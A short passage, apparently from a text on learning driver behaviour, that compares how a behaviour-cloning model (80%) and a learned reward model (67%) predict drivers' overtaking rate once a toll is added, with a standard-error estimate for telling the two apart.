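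The toll prediction would also be a fair test of the model. A clone that had never encountered a toll would have no basis for predicting anything other than 80%, while the reward model predicts 67%. In 100 independent decisions, an overtaking rate near 67% would have a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, so the two predictions could be told apart fairly reliably. If drivers instead stopped overtaking altogether, the error might lie in the assumed cost of the toll, in the reward, or in the assumption that people respond to a small charge by weighing it against the benefit of overtaking.
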